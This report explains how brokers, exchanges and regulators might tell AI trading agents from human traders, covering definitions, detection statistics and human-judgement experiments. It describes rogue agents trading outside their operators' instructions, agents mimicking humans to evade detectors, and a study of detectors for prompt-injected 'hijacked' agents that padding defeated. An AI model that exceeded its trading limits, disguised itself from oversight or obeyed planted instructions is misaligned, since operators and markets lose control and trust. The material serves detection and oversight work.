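# Telling AI agents from human traders: methods, tests and limits

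## What it means to ask whether a trader is a machine

Most large exchanges match buyers and sellers by computer and don't tell either side who the other is. A person who trades there may be dealing with another person, a simple program that follows fixed rules, or an artificial intelligence that chooses its own trades. Detection means trying to tell these apart using an account's trading records, its website activity, or its response to a test.

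Suppose sellers offer a share at $20.05 and buyers bid $20.03. The exchange keeps these offers in an order book, a running list of unfilled orders ranked by price and then by time of arrival. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book until someone agrees to that price. A market order sets no price and takes the best one available. At 10:14:07 someone sends a market order to buy 100 shares, and the exchange matches it with a limit order waiting at $20.05. Both traders get the same report of 100 shares traded at $20.05 at 10:14:07. Neither learns the other's name, even at settlement, because a clearing house steps in as seller to the buyer and as buyer to the seller.

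Almost every major financial market is a continuous double auction, in which buyers may post bids and sellers may post asking prices at any moment, and either may accept the other's price. There is no auctioneer, and no step requires traders to give their names. *Studies of Interactions Between Human Traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a review for the British government by De Luca, Szostek, Cartlidge and colleagues (2011), says that a trader on such a market "never knows" whether the counterparty, the other side of the trade, is human.

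In some markets, each side knows the other's firm. When a dealer sells to a customer, the customer usually asks for a quote and the two negotiate in private. In 2011, De Luca and colleagues could assume that people did most of this work and that computers only helped with the calculations. That assumption is no longer safe, and the firm's name does not show whether the trader is a machine, because a quote from a well-known bank may come from a person or from the bank's software.

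### Who can see what

The trader at the screen has the least information of anyone involved, because others have access to records and tests that the trader does not.

| Observer | What the observer sees | Tests within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Counterparty | Own trades, plus the public book and trade reports | Guesses from market-wide patterns; small orders sent as probes |
| Public | Prices, quantities and times; on a public blockchain, the full history of each address | Statistics on the whole market, or on one address |
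| Exchange | Every order, change and cancellation, with the member firm that sent it | Timing and pattern analysis of each firm's orders |
| Broker | The customer's name, device, connection and account history, and how each order came in | Analysis of website behaviour; a direct question or task for the customer |
| Regulator | Records it can demand from many brokers and exchanges | Linking accounts across markets; requiring an explanation |

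An exchange has the fullest record of order flow, the sequence of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that an account produces. But it may receive the orders of thousands of retail customers through one broker's connection, and then it cannot easily tell which orders came from the same customer. The broker can, but only for its own customers. In some markets, orders also carry a label showing that a program generated them, which is useful to the extent that senders fill it in honestly.

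So whether anyone can tell that a trader is a machine depends on what they can observe. A broker might quickly identify an agent that every counterparty on the exchange would take for a human, because the broker can see that the customer's mouse never moves.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether a trader is a machine usually want to know whether the account is automated, whether an AI makes its decisions, who operates it, or whether anyone authorised what it does.

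An account is a bot if software carries out its actions without a person making each one. A bot is an AI agent if its decisions come from a language model or another learned system rather than fixed rules. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. A rogue agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator authorised, whether or not the operator could still stop it.

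An account at Robinhood, an American retail broker, shows that the four are distinct. In September 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced an in-app service that lets a customer open a dedicated account for an AI agent, choose the model that runs it and set its limits. The agent can reach only the money in that account. By default, the customer must approve each trade, but can switch that requirement off.

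Suppose a customer puts $2,000 in an account and tells a language model to buy $200 of Ford stock every Monday without asking for approval. The account is now a bot. The model places the orders but decides almost nothing, and a short script would work just as well. If the customer then tells the model to watch the market overnight and buy whatever looks cheap, the model chooses the stock, the time and the amount, and the bot becomes an AI agent. A single order from the bot can be identical, when it reaches the exchange, to one from the AI agent.

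Knowing that an AI makes the decisions does not establish who is responsible for it. The customer gave the instruction, Robinhood hosts the agent, and an outside laboratory built the model. By the definition above, the customer is the operator, but legal liability is less clear. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) found it unclear who would be liable if a trade went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on the agent's suggestions is like acting on something from the internet or a friend. If a thief is using the customer's password, the account is not in the operator's name.

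Suppose the customer told the agent to keep to large companies, but it buys shares in a tiny one. The broker knows whose account it is, that the account is automated and that a model chose the trade. But somebody still has to compare the trade with the customer's instruction to find out that the agent disobeyed.

Authorisation also differs from legality. If an operator tells an agent to manipulate a price and the agent obeys, the operator has broken the law but the agent is not rogue. The question of authorisation applies to human traders too, and banks worried about rogue traders long before they used trading software.

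*Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports that, according to the research lab Transluce, AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the cryptocurrency exchange Quidax on 19 and 20 September 2026. The trades failed. If AI agents sent them, the trades were automated and involved AI, but we still don't know who was running the agents or whether anybody had asked them to trade.

### Between a program and a person

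Fixed-rule algorithms are the oldest kind of automated trader. One might split a large order into equal slices and send a slice every five minutes; another might keep a bid and an offer a set distance either side of the current price. These bots are not AI agents, and they are widespread. De Luca and colleagues cite common estimates of the robots' share of trading on major European and American share exchanges, but the estimates are loose and differ between the paper's abstract and introduction. One gives 30 to 70 per cent, and the other gives about 50 per cent for Europe and nearer 75 per cent for the United States. Even at the low figure, automated trading was so common by 2011 that knowing a counterparty was automated gave a trader little information.

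Developers train a reinforcement-learning trader by letting a program try actions in a real or simulated market, scoring the results, usually by profit, and adjusting the program so that actions with good scores become more likely. The result is a learned policy, which maps market conditions to orders. The developers never write a rule for when to buy, and they may struggle to put the policy into words. Such a trader counts as an AI agent in this report even though it cannot read or write, so a test that looks for signs of a language model would miss it.

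These two kinds overlap in practice. Liz Martin, who heads Coinbase's institutional business, told Ang that algorithmic traders have used machine learning "forever". An order-slicing program may follow a fixed schedule but use a learned forecast of trading volume to set the size of each slice. Whether an AI "makes the decisions" therefore depends on which decision one means: what to buy, when to buy it, or how to buy it.

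A language-model agent reads a text instruction, perhaps with some news and a table of prices, and then calls a trading tool to place an order. It can also write a fixed-rule program that trades on its own. In that case an AI designed the strategy, but no AI is running when the program places orders. The account's trading records would look like those of any other simple bot, and it would be correct to classify them that way.

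A person may ask a chatbot what to buy and then type in the order. A broker who studies the typing and clicking will correctly find a human being, but this finding can be misleading because a model chose the trade. If thousands of customers ask the same model the same question, their trades may move together as if one program had placed them.

In the other, an agent proposes each trade and a person approves it, which is Robinhood's default. The definition of a bot fits badly here because a person takes part in each action, if only by pressing a button. How much that matters depends on how the person reviews the proposals. Someone who reads each one and rejects a third of them is making decisions, while someone who approves everything is not. But even automatic approval leaves human traces in the record, because the orders arrive after a human delay and never while the customer is asleep.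 A detector that relied on timing would therefore tend to classify this account as human.

### The imitation game, with money in it

The best-known test for telling a machine from a person is the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A questioner exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the questioner, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the questioner would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He proposed this question as a substitute for asking whether machines can think.

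In Turing's imitation game, the questioner could ask for a sonnet or a sum. A trader looking at an order book can't ask questions and sees only prices, quantities and times, so disguise can be trivially easy. A ten-line script that buys fifty shares every few days, at irregular hours, looks just like a person who does the same. A program can therefore pass the trading version of the game without any intelligence.

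The players also have money at stake, which changes what they are trying to do. De Luca and colleagues describe the laboratory markets that the economist Vernon Smith began running in the late 1950s. Smith gave every buyer a secret maximum price and every seller a secret minimum, and rewarded each according to the gap between that limit and the price they traded at. If a buyer with a limit of $1.50 and a seller with a limit of $0.20 agree on $1.00, the buyer gains $0.50 and the seller $0.80. Neither earns anything for seeming human. On a real exchange, too, a bot has reason to look like a person only if that makes it money, perhaps because others would trade differently against a known machine or because the venue bans bots.

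Mimicry, an agent's imitation of human behaviour, whether instructed, trained or incidental, can therefore put the agent at a disadvantage. De Luca and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that software's earlier victories over human traders came mainly from speed, and perhaps also from the artificial design of the experiments. If so, bots of that kind would lose much of their advantage by slowing to a human pace. A newer language-model agent that makes its money by reading company reports overnight would probably lose less by waiting a few seconds before each order.

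Turing's questioner also knew that exactly one of the two players was the machine, and could count on the other to help. Human traders don't particularly want to prove that they are human, and many would rather reveal nothing. A trader also doesn't know how many of the others are machines, which matters a good deal in deciding how far to trust any test.

### How far AI agents trade in late 2026

The clearest figures come from Robinhood, which opened its platform to customers' own agents in May 2026. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts, about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 29 million customers Roberts reports. The share of assets is smaller. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, puts the assets in agent accounts at over $250 million, or about 0.06 per cent of the nearly $400 billion on the whole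 platform. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the call that use was accelerating.

Robinhood says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which Roberts describes as agents "transacting" that often. But a tool use is not necessarily a trade, because the same tools also supply market data and the contents of the customer's portfolio. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure averages about 200 uses per account per day, which seems more like checking prices than buying shares.

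The brokers eToro and Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, and the crypto exchanges OKX, Binance and Bybit have added agent features. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics company Nansen, told Ang that trading through agents instead of clicking buttons would be the norm by 2028, with the turning point in 2027. His company stands to gain from busy crypto markets. His forecast is also partly about how customers place orders, since a customer who tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford no longer clicks buttons but still decides what to buy.

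Professional traders at large institutions expect slower change. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), they thought that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but other evidence leans the same way. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the firms had generative AI in production, with few signs of autonomy. Greenwich found that 52 per cent of the firms it surveyed expected to add staff in desk coverage, though hiring is weak evidence, since a desk might need more people to supervise its agents.

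However, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reported in July that major American banks were already giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. The extent of this use is hard to judge. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises scepticism about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because there is no clear definition to check them against. An "agent" on a trading desk could be a program that places orders or one that drafts the morning summary.

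These figures count accounts, dollars, tool uses, firms or jobs. None measures the share of trades that an AI decides, which is what a trader wondering who or what was on the other side of that $20.05 sale would most like to know.

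## How to set up a detection test and read its result

A detector is any procedure, manual or automatic, that labels an account as human or machine. Describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of machines it labels correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of humans it wrongly labels as machines. Measuring either requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which accounts are human.

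Suppose a broker suspects that some customers have connected AI agents without saying so, and guesses that agents trade at odd hours. To test this, the broker states exactly what it is testing for, collects accounts that it knows are traded by people or by agents, and chooses what evidence and how many trades to use. It then sets a threshold using some of those accounts and measures the errors on others. Finally, it repeats the measurement with agents told to imitate people, and with AI models not used to build the detector.

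### Stating the hypothesis

"This account is a bot" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify whether an AI makes the decisions. The broker could instead test whether a language model, not a person, chose most of an account's trades in October. Before looking at any data, it should decide how to classify borderline cases, such as a customer who approves each trade an agent proposes. Otherwise it will be tempted to classify them in whatever way makes the detector look better.

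The broker also needs a comparison group. If it compares AI agents only with people who click buttons, its detector may flag any automated trading, including a short script that buys shares every Monday. The broker can check for this mistake by running the detector on known fixed-rule bots and seeing whether it flags most of them as AI.

The comparison group can greatly change the error rate. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked agents, which are AI agents that an attacker has redirected by planting instructions in the text they read. One detector wrongly flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39 per cent of the harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult set. A single false-positive rate for this detector would mean little without a description of the sessions used to measure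 it.

### Finding accounts of known status

The most reliable way for a broker to know who or what runs an account is to set up the account itself. It can pay people to trade under supervision and run its own agents on the same platform, in the same weeks, with the same amount of money and the same goals. This is expensive, and people may trade differently when watched. Studying customers who have registered an agent costs less, but they may not resemble customers who hide one.

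Having experts look at accounts and guess is even easier, but a detector trained on their guesses learns to reproduce them. If the experts call anything that trades at 3 a.m. a bot, a detector that looks for trades at 3 a.m. will score almost perfectly against their labels, whether bots or people run the accounts. Weak ground truth also limits a classifier of trading bots on the Solana blockchain.

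Even correct labels can mislead if the human and machine accounts were collected from different sources. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) re-examined the public collections of Twitter accounts that researchers use to train bot detectors. In one popular collection, they could separate humans from bots with 98 per cent accuracy by checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake", because the humans had come from an earlier project on natural disasters.

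Hays and colleagues then trained a detector on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out. They repeated this for ten collections. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that the detector labels correctly. Guessing scores 50 per cent. Seven of the ten scores were between 52 and 62 per cent. The other three ran from 77 to 84 per cent, but the collections tested in those cases shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

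Computer security has the same problem. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained a detector of malicious phone apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones mostly from Chinese stores. It caught 96 per cent of the malicious apps. When they took both kinds from Google's store, it caught 85 per cent. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was Google's web address. A broker would make the same mistake if it compared people's trades from a calm year with agents' trades from a volatile one. A very simple rule that works suspiciously well is a warning sign of this mistake.

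The sample should also include the people most likely to resemble machines. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the essays. The figure fell to 12 per cent after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, so help from an AI made them look more human. At a broker, the customers most at risk of being wrongly flagged might be those who trade on a fixed schedule or live in a distant time zone.

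A small sample can't establish a low false-positive rate. If a detector flags none of *n* known humans, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false-positive rate is still about 3/*n*. A detector that flags none of 300 people could therefore still have a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which would mean wrongly flagging 10,000 out of a million human customers.

### Choosing the evidence

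Suppose the broker sorts orders by time of day and finds the following pattern in accounts of known status.

| | Day | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human orders | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of agent orders | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio, agent to human | 0.71 | 1 | 3 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the account is an agent, divided by its probability if the account is human. A night order has a ratio of 3, so it triples the odds that the account is an agent. An evening order has a ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds.

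Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two groups are overall. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities for each possible observation. Here that gives ½ × (0.20 + 0 + 0.20) = 0.20. TV ranges from 0, when the groups behave identically, to 1, when they have no behavior in common.

TV sets a limit on accuracy. Suppose there are equal numbers of humans and agents, and the broker must classify an account from one observation *x*. It can't do better than to name whichever group is likelier to produce *x*. Writing *H*(*x*) and *A*(*x*) for the two probabilities, this guess is right for a share ½ max(*H*(*x*), *A*(*x*)) of all cases. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, so

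max(*H*, *A*) = ½ (*H* + *A* + |*H* − *A*|).

Now add this up over every possible *x*. The *H* terms sum to 1, the *A* terms sum to 1, and the gaps sum to 2 × TV. The total is 1 + TV, and half of it is the best possible accuracy:

best accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

In the example, the limit is 60 per cent, which the broker reaches by labelling night orders as agent orders and day orders as human, and tossing a coin for evening orders. No program can do better using the time of day alone. Schnell expresses the same limit as a minimum error of (1 − TV)/2, and stresses that it depends on the evidence, not the detector. Improving on it requires better evidence, or more of it.

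A poor score doesn't prove that the limit is low, as Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*. If a detector is 70 per cent accurate on two groups of equal size, the total variation distance (TV) between them is at least 0.4, but a detector that is 52 per cent accurate might just be a bad detector.

If a test flags any account that matches a set number of traits, adding more traits makes it more likely to flag humans by chance. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, analyses a system that checks 1,000 traits, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching, and flags anyone who matches 15 or more. An innocent person would have practically no chance of matching 15 traits chosen in advance, but there are so many ways to pick 15 from 1,000 that the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million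 innocents. The broker should therefore choose its traits before it sees the results, and test the whole rule, not each trait, on known humans.

### How many trades it takes

One trade usually gives very little evidence of whether the trader is a human or an agent. Suppose the broker scores each trade, and the scores for humans and agents form two bell curves of the same width with centres 0.1 standard deviations apart. The curves overlap almost entirely, so TV is about 0.04 and the best accuracy from one trade is about 52 per cent.

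Averaging many trades from the same account helps because the random variation shrinks while the difference between the groups stays the same. If the trades are independent, averaging *n* of them shrinks the random variation by a factor of √*n*, so groups that are 0.1 standard deviations apart on a single trade are 0.1 × √*n* apart on the average. That is 1 standard deviation after 100 trades and about 3.2 after 1,000. The best possible accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point half that distance above its centre.

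| Trades per account | Best accuracy, independent trades | Best accuracy if accounts also have lasting habits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 52 | 64% | 62% |
| 100 | 69% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 68% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 69% |

The customer whose agent buys Ford stock every Monday makes 52 trades a year and would need about 19 years to reach 1,000. For an account that trades this rarely, trading records alone may never be enough to tell whether an agent or a person is trading.

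The last column assumes that 1 per cent of the variance in scores comes from each account's lasting habits, such as trading a little faster than average or a little later in the day. These habits differ between accounts by a standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the gap between the average scores of humans and agents. Thousands of trades would reveal an account's habits almost exactly, but the two groups would still be only one standard deviation apart, so accuracy can't rise above 69 per cent however long the broker waits.

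Real trades depend on one another in other ways too. An agent that splits one purchase into twenty orders has made only one decision, and a piece of news can set off a burst of similar trades. For correlations that fade with time, Pollanen suggests dividing the number of observations by twice the time over which they fade. If the correlation lasts for about five trades, 1,000 trades count as about 100 independent ones, and the best possible accuracy drops from 94 to 69 per cent. If a broker overlooks this dependence, its accuracy on new accounts will level off much sooner than the formula predicts.

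A change of strategy also weakens the result. Suppose the broker flags any account whose average over 1,000 trades is closer to the agents' centre than to the humans'. This rule catches 94 per cent of agents. If the agents change strategy after 500 trades and then score exactly like people, their averages shift to around the midpoint between the groups, so the rule catches only half of them. A broker that knew when the change happened could use only the first 500 trades and reach 87 per cent accuracy, but it generally won't know.

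### Setting the threshold and scoring new accounts

Most detectors give each account a score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more agents but also wrongly flags more people. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes it in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen agent scores higher than a randomly chosen human. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

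A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly. In the bell-curve example with 1,000 independent trades per account, the AUROC is 0.99, but a detector with its threshold at the midpoint wrongly flags about 6 per cent of humans. If the broker raises the threshold until the detector flags only 1 per cent of them, sensitivity falls to 80 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it falls to 53 per cent. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) recommends reporting sensitivity at a low false-positive rate.

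The broker should set the threshold on one group of known accounts and measure the errors on another, because a threshold partly fits chance features of the accounts used to set it. Abbasi and colleagues set one detector's threshold to catch 80 per cent of the attacks in its training data, and it caught 68 per cent of those in the test data. If they had adjusted the threshold on the test data, their results would not have shown this shortfall, though it would still have occurred in actual use.

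The training and test trades need to come from separate accounts, not just be different trades from the same accounts. Otherwise the detector can learn to recognise particular customers, and its score will drop when new ones arrive. The test trades should also come from a later period than the training trades, as they would in real use. Such mistakes are common even among specialists. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73 per cent had at least partly used information in training that would not be available in practice. Every paper had at least three of the ten faults they looked for.

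### Repeating the test with mimics and unfamiliar models

A detector that works on agents behaving normally may fail on agents that try to hide. The broker should therefore tell its test agents to trade like people, give them a description of what the detector looks for, and measure sensitivity again at the same threshold. It should also record the agents' profits, since mimicry is less of a threat if it makes the strategy unprofitable.

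A detector can be easy to evade if it relies on something the other side controls. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested relied heavily on the length of the text the agent had read. When they added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 77 to 3 per cent. They didn't check whether the padded attacks would still have worked on the agents, so the result shows that the detector was fragile but doesn't show how well a real attacker would have done.

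A detector may have learned the quirks of the agents it was trained on, so it needs a separate test on unfamiliar models. The broker can leave every agent built on one company's model out of the training data, then test the detector on those agents alone. Research on hijacked agents suggests that performance can drop severely. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one benchmark, a standard set of test cases, and ran them on another. All five did about as well as guessing, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The best of the five designs reached 0.996 when trained on the second benchmark, so that benchmark was not especially hard.

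Liu compared fifteen tools for detecting the planted instructions themselves. The tool that did best on one benchmark caught 2 per cent of the attacks on another, at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports the same pattern in text detection and attributes it to stylistic cues specific to each dataset.

Abbasi and colleagues also asked a language model that had been trained on neither benchmark whether each action served the user's goal. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on the benchmark where the other detectors had failed. That score may slightly overstate its performance, because the prompt's developer had evaluated it on the same benchmark. Still, the result suggests that a detector based on the meaning of an action may last longer than one based on surface habits. It is uncertain whether this holds for trading, since an order contains far less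 meaning than a written instruction.

### Could perfect mimicry defeat every detector?

Two papers from 2023 take opposing views on detecting AI-written text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argued that detection would become harder as language models improved. They proved that no detector's AUROC can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. If TV is below 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC below 0.7. Catching 90 per cent of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

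The mathematics is not in dispute, but the argument also assumes that total variation distance (TV) falls as models improve, and the evidence for that was weaker. Sadasivan and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, had a smaller estimated TV from human text. They made the estimate feasible by sorting the whole vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of what makes a text distinctive.

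Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector seldom has to judge from a single text. Someone who suspects a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. Unless the two groups write identically, TV between *collections* of texts approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed for detection grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is measured between single texts. In one experiment, giving a simple detector two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Their main result assumes independent texts from an unchanging source. They extended it to texts that depend on one another and found that detection then requires more texts.

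Later work has mostly refined the two positions. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) restates the pessimistic position, calling detection a "transient phenomenon" that lasts only until models come close enough to human writing. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) supports the optimistic position, but its bounds weaken as more of a machine's output becomes human-like. If half of the output is human-like, the same guarantee requires four times as much text. Schnell sees no contradiction between the 2023 papers, because one describes what happens as the groups become more alike and the other describes how more evidence helps detect any remaining difference.

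Garland raises a different objection, which applies even if AI never improves. Both 2023 papers treat human writing as a single known source, but people write differently, and the examiner doesn't know how a particular student normally writes. Suppose that for 10 per cent of students, the TV between their writing and the AI's is at most 0.05. A detector that catches 80 per cent of AI texts must then wrongly flag at least 75 per cent of those students, or 7.5 per cent of all students. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

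For trading, the optimistic view seems right about busy accounts whose agents make little effort to hide, because small differences add up over thousands of orders. It is much less useful for an account that trades once a week. And if some people trade like the agent, the broker can't tell them apart by collecting more orders from the same account. It would need another kind of evidence, such as how the customer uses its website.

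### What a flag is worth

The formula (1 + TV)/2 applies when there are equal numbers of humans and machines, which is rare outside a laboratory. The base rate, the share of machines among all accounts examined, strongly affects how likely a flagged account is to be a machine. Given Robinhood's 0.5 per cent, a broker could plausibly start with a base rate of 1 per cent.

If 10,000 of a million accounts belong to agents, a detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and a 3 per cent false-positive rate would correctly flag 9,500 of them. It would also flag 29,700 of the 990,000 human accounts, so only 24 per cent of its flags would be right. The detector would label 97 per cent of all accounts correctly, but labelling every account human would be correct for 99 per cent.

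| | AI agents | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Targets among them | 10,000 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 3% | 0.1% |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | about 10 |
| False flags | 29,700 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 1% |

The same calculation is quicker with the likelihood ratio. Pollanen explains that the odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Here the ratio is 95/3, or about 32, and the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the odds after a flag are about 32 to 99, a probability of about 24 per cent.

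People tend to misread "95 per cent sensitivity" as a 95 per cent chance that a flagged account is an agent. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends working with counts of cases instead of percentages, which reduces the error. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted in computer intrusion detection more than twenty years after Stefan Axelsson warned the field about it. In a recent example from Abbasi and colleagues, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.88 would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions were attacks.

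An unflagged account is much easier to interpret than a flagged one. The detector misses 500 agents and correctly passes 960,300 humans, so only about 1 unflagged account in 1,900 is an agent. That figure holds only if the detector's sensitivity is 95 per cent. If nobody has tested the detector on agents that hide, finding no agents is weak evidence that there are none.

Rogue agents are a harder case because they are presumably much rarer. Suppose there are 10 in a million accounts, and the detector has 99 per cent sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which is better than most detectors achieve. It will probably find all 10, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only about 1 flag in 100 will be correct. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) works through almost the same calculation for astronomers searching for alien radio signals, with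 10 artificial signals among a million natural ones.

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Showing that the rate is that low would require testing about 300,000 accounts known to be innocent and getting no false flags.

A second test is usually more practical. If it has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, then an account that fails both has about a 91 per cent chance of being rogue. But a person who trades at night on a fixed schedule could easily fail two tests that rely on timing, and the second flag would then add almost no evidence. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the operator's record of what the agent was told to do.

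## How well people recognise machine traders

People can also act as detectors, and their guesses must be scored against ground truth like any other detector's. Researchers have run such tests far more often on conversations than on price charts, and hardly ever on traders.

### Real prices and shuffled ones

The best-known attempt in finance is a web game, which *Is It Real, or Is It Randomized?* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2010) describes as a financial "Turing test". Players saw two moving price charts. One replayed a real asset's past prices, such as those of gold or the Nasdaq share index, and the other used the same price changes in random order. If a price goes 100, 101, 102, 100, its changes are +1, +1 and −2. Shuffling them to −2, +1, +1 gives 100, 98, 99, 100. This keeps the average and size of the changes the same but removes any pattern in their order. Players clicked on the chart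 they thought was real and immediately learned whether they were right.

The 78 players made 8,015 guesses on eight sets of data. Those who worked in finance got 73.6 per cent right and the others 72.2 per cent, so professional experience seems to have made little difference. On every data set, random guessing would have had at most a 0.5 per cent chance of matching the group's score.

That is strong evidence of some skill, but the skill was sometimes slight. On the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, 26 players got 506 of 910 guesses right, or 55.6 per cent. In an earlier experiment, Keogh and Kasetty asked twelve management professors to sort six charts into real and random. The professors also got 55.6 per cent right, which Keogh and Kasetty concluded was no better than guessing. The same score led to opposite conclusions mainly because the exchange-rate experiment had more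 than ten times as many guesses.

One player wrote that the task was impossible at first, but that they soon saw a pattern and could often pick the real chart in under a second. In some data sets the real chart was smoother than the shuffled one, and in others it was rougher. Burns (2010), in *Some Hypotheses about ARORA, the Financial Turing Test*, suspected that this difference in texture explained most of the players' success. In a smooth chart, a rise tends to follow a rise, and shuffling destroys that tendency. Burns also noticed that the texture of real prices changes over time, while the texture of shuffled prices does not. On this view, the players had learned a side effect of how the experimenters made the fakes, much as a Twitter bot detector can learn to rely on the word "earthquake".

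Burns proposed making better fakes, with the same smoothness as the real prices. Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2014), in *What do humans perceive in asset returns?*, later tried a version of this with players recruited online. They generated each change *y* from the one before it:

*y*ₜ = *c* + *φ* *y*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ.

Here *φ* sets how strongly one change carries over into the next, *c* sets the average, and *ε* is a random shock. The researchers chose the values to match the real data. Players still beat chance convincingly on five of the eight data sets, so they were using more than simple smoothness. But Burns had asked for shocks that are occasionally very large, as real ones are, whereas the fakes drew theirs from a bell curve and kept the same texture throughout. Players could therefore have looked for sudden jumps or changes in texture, so Burns's explanation may still be mostly right.

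A perfect score in this game would show that a player can tell real price series from shuffled ones, but not that the player can recognise a machine trader. The real prices came from thousands of traders, some of them surely programs, and no trader produced the shuffled ones.

The game suggests that people can learn subtle patterns in financial data when someone tells them the answers. In the 2014 experiment, players scored better in the last fifth of their guesses than in the first fifth on all but one of the shuffled data sets. Traders on a real exchange can't learn this way because nobody tells them afterwards whether the counterparty was a machine.

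### Kashyap's test for traders

In *Imitation in the Imitation Game*, Kashyap (2017) proposed a Turing test for trading programs. It would involve less interaction than a conversation, and the judge would keep checking measures of risk and return. These might include the Sharpe ratio (the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the returns vary) and the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). The program should also show a trader's confidence, which the judge could measure by how often results fell within its predicted ranges.

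Kashyap notes that the result depends on the judge, since "different individuals are satisfied with different levels of impersonation". A novice might accept a program that an exchange's surveillance staff would spot in minutes. But Kashyap doesn't specify how skilled the judge should be, the pass mark, the number of trades or the length of the test. The suggested role model for the program is Michael Douglas in the film *Wall Street* rather than a real trader.

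With one year of returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1, as large as the gap between a mediocre trader and a very good one. A judge relying on Sharpe ratios would need many years of records to tell two traders apart, let alone decide which was human.

Kashyap would let a program succeed either by duplicating a human trader or by beating the quantitative benchmarks, but a program can beat the benchmarks without trading like a human. A program that never had a losing month would meet the benchmarks, but any sensible judge would take it for a machine or a fraud.

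### Talking to the suspect

Most of what researchers know about how well people recognise machines comes from typed conversation. Conversation gives the judge far more information than an order book does, so the results probably overstate how well a trader would do.

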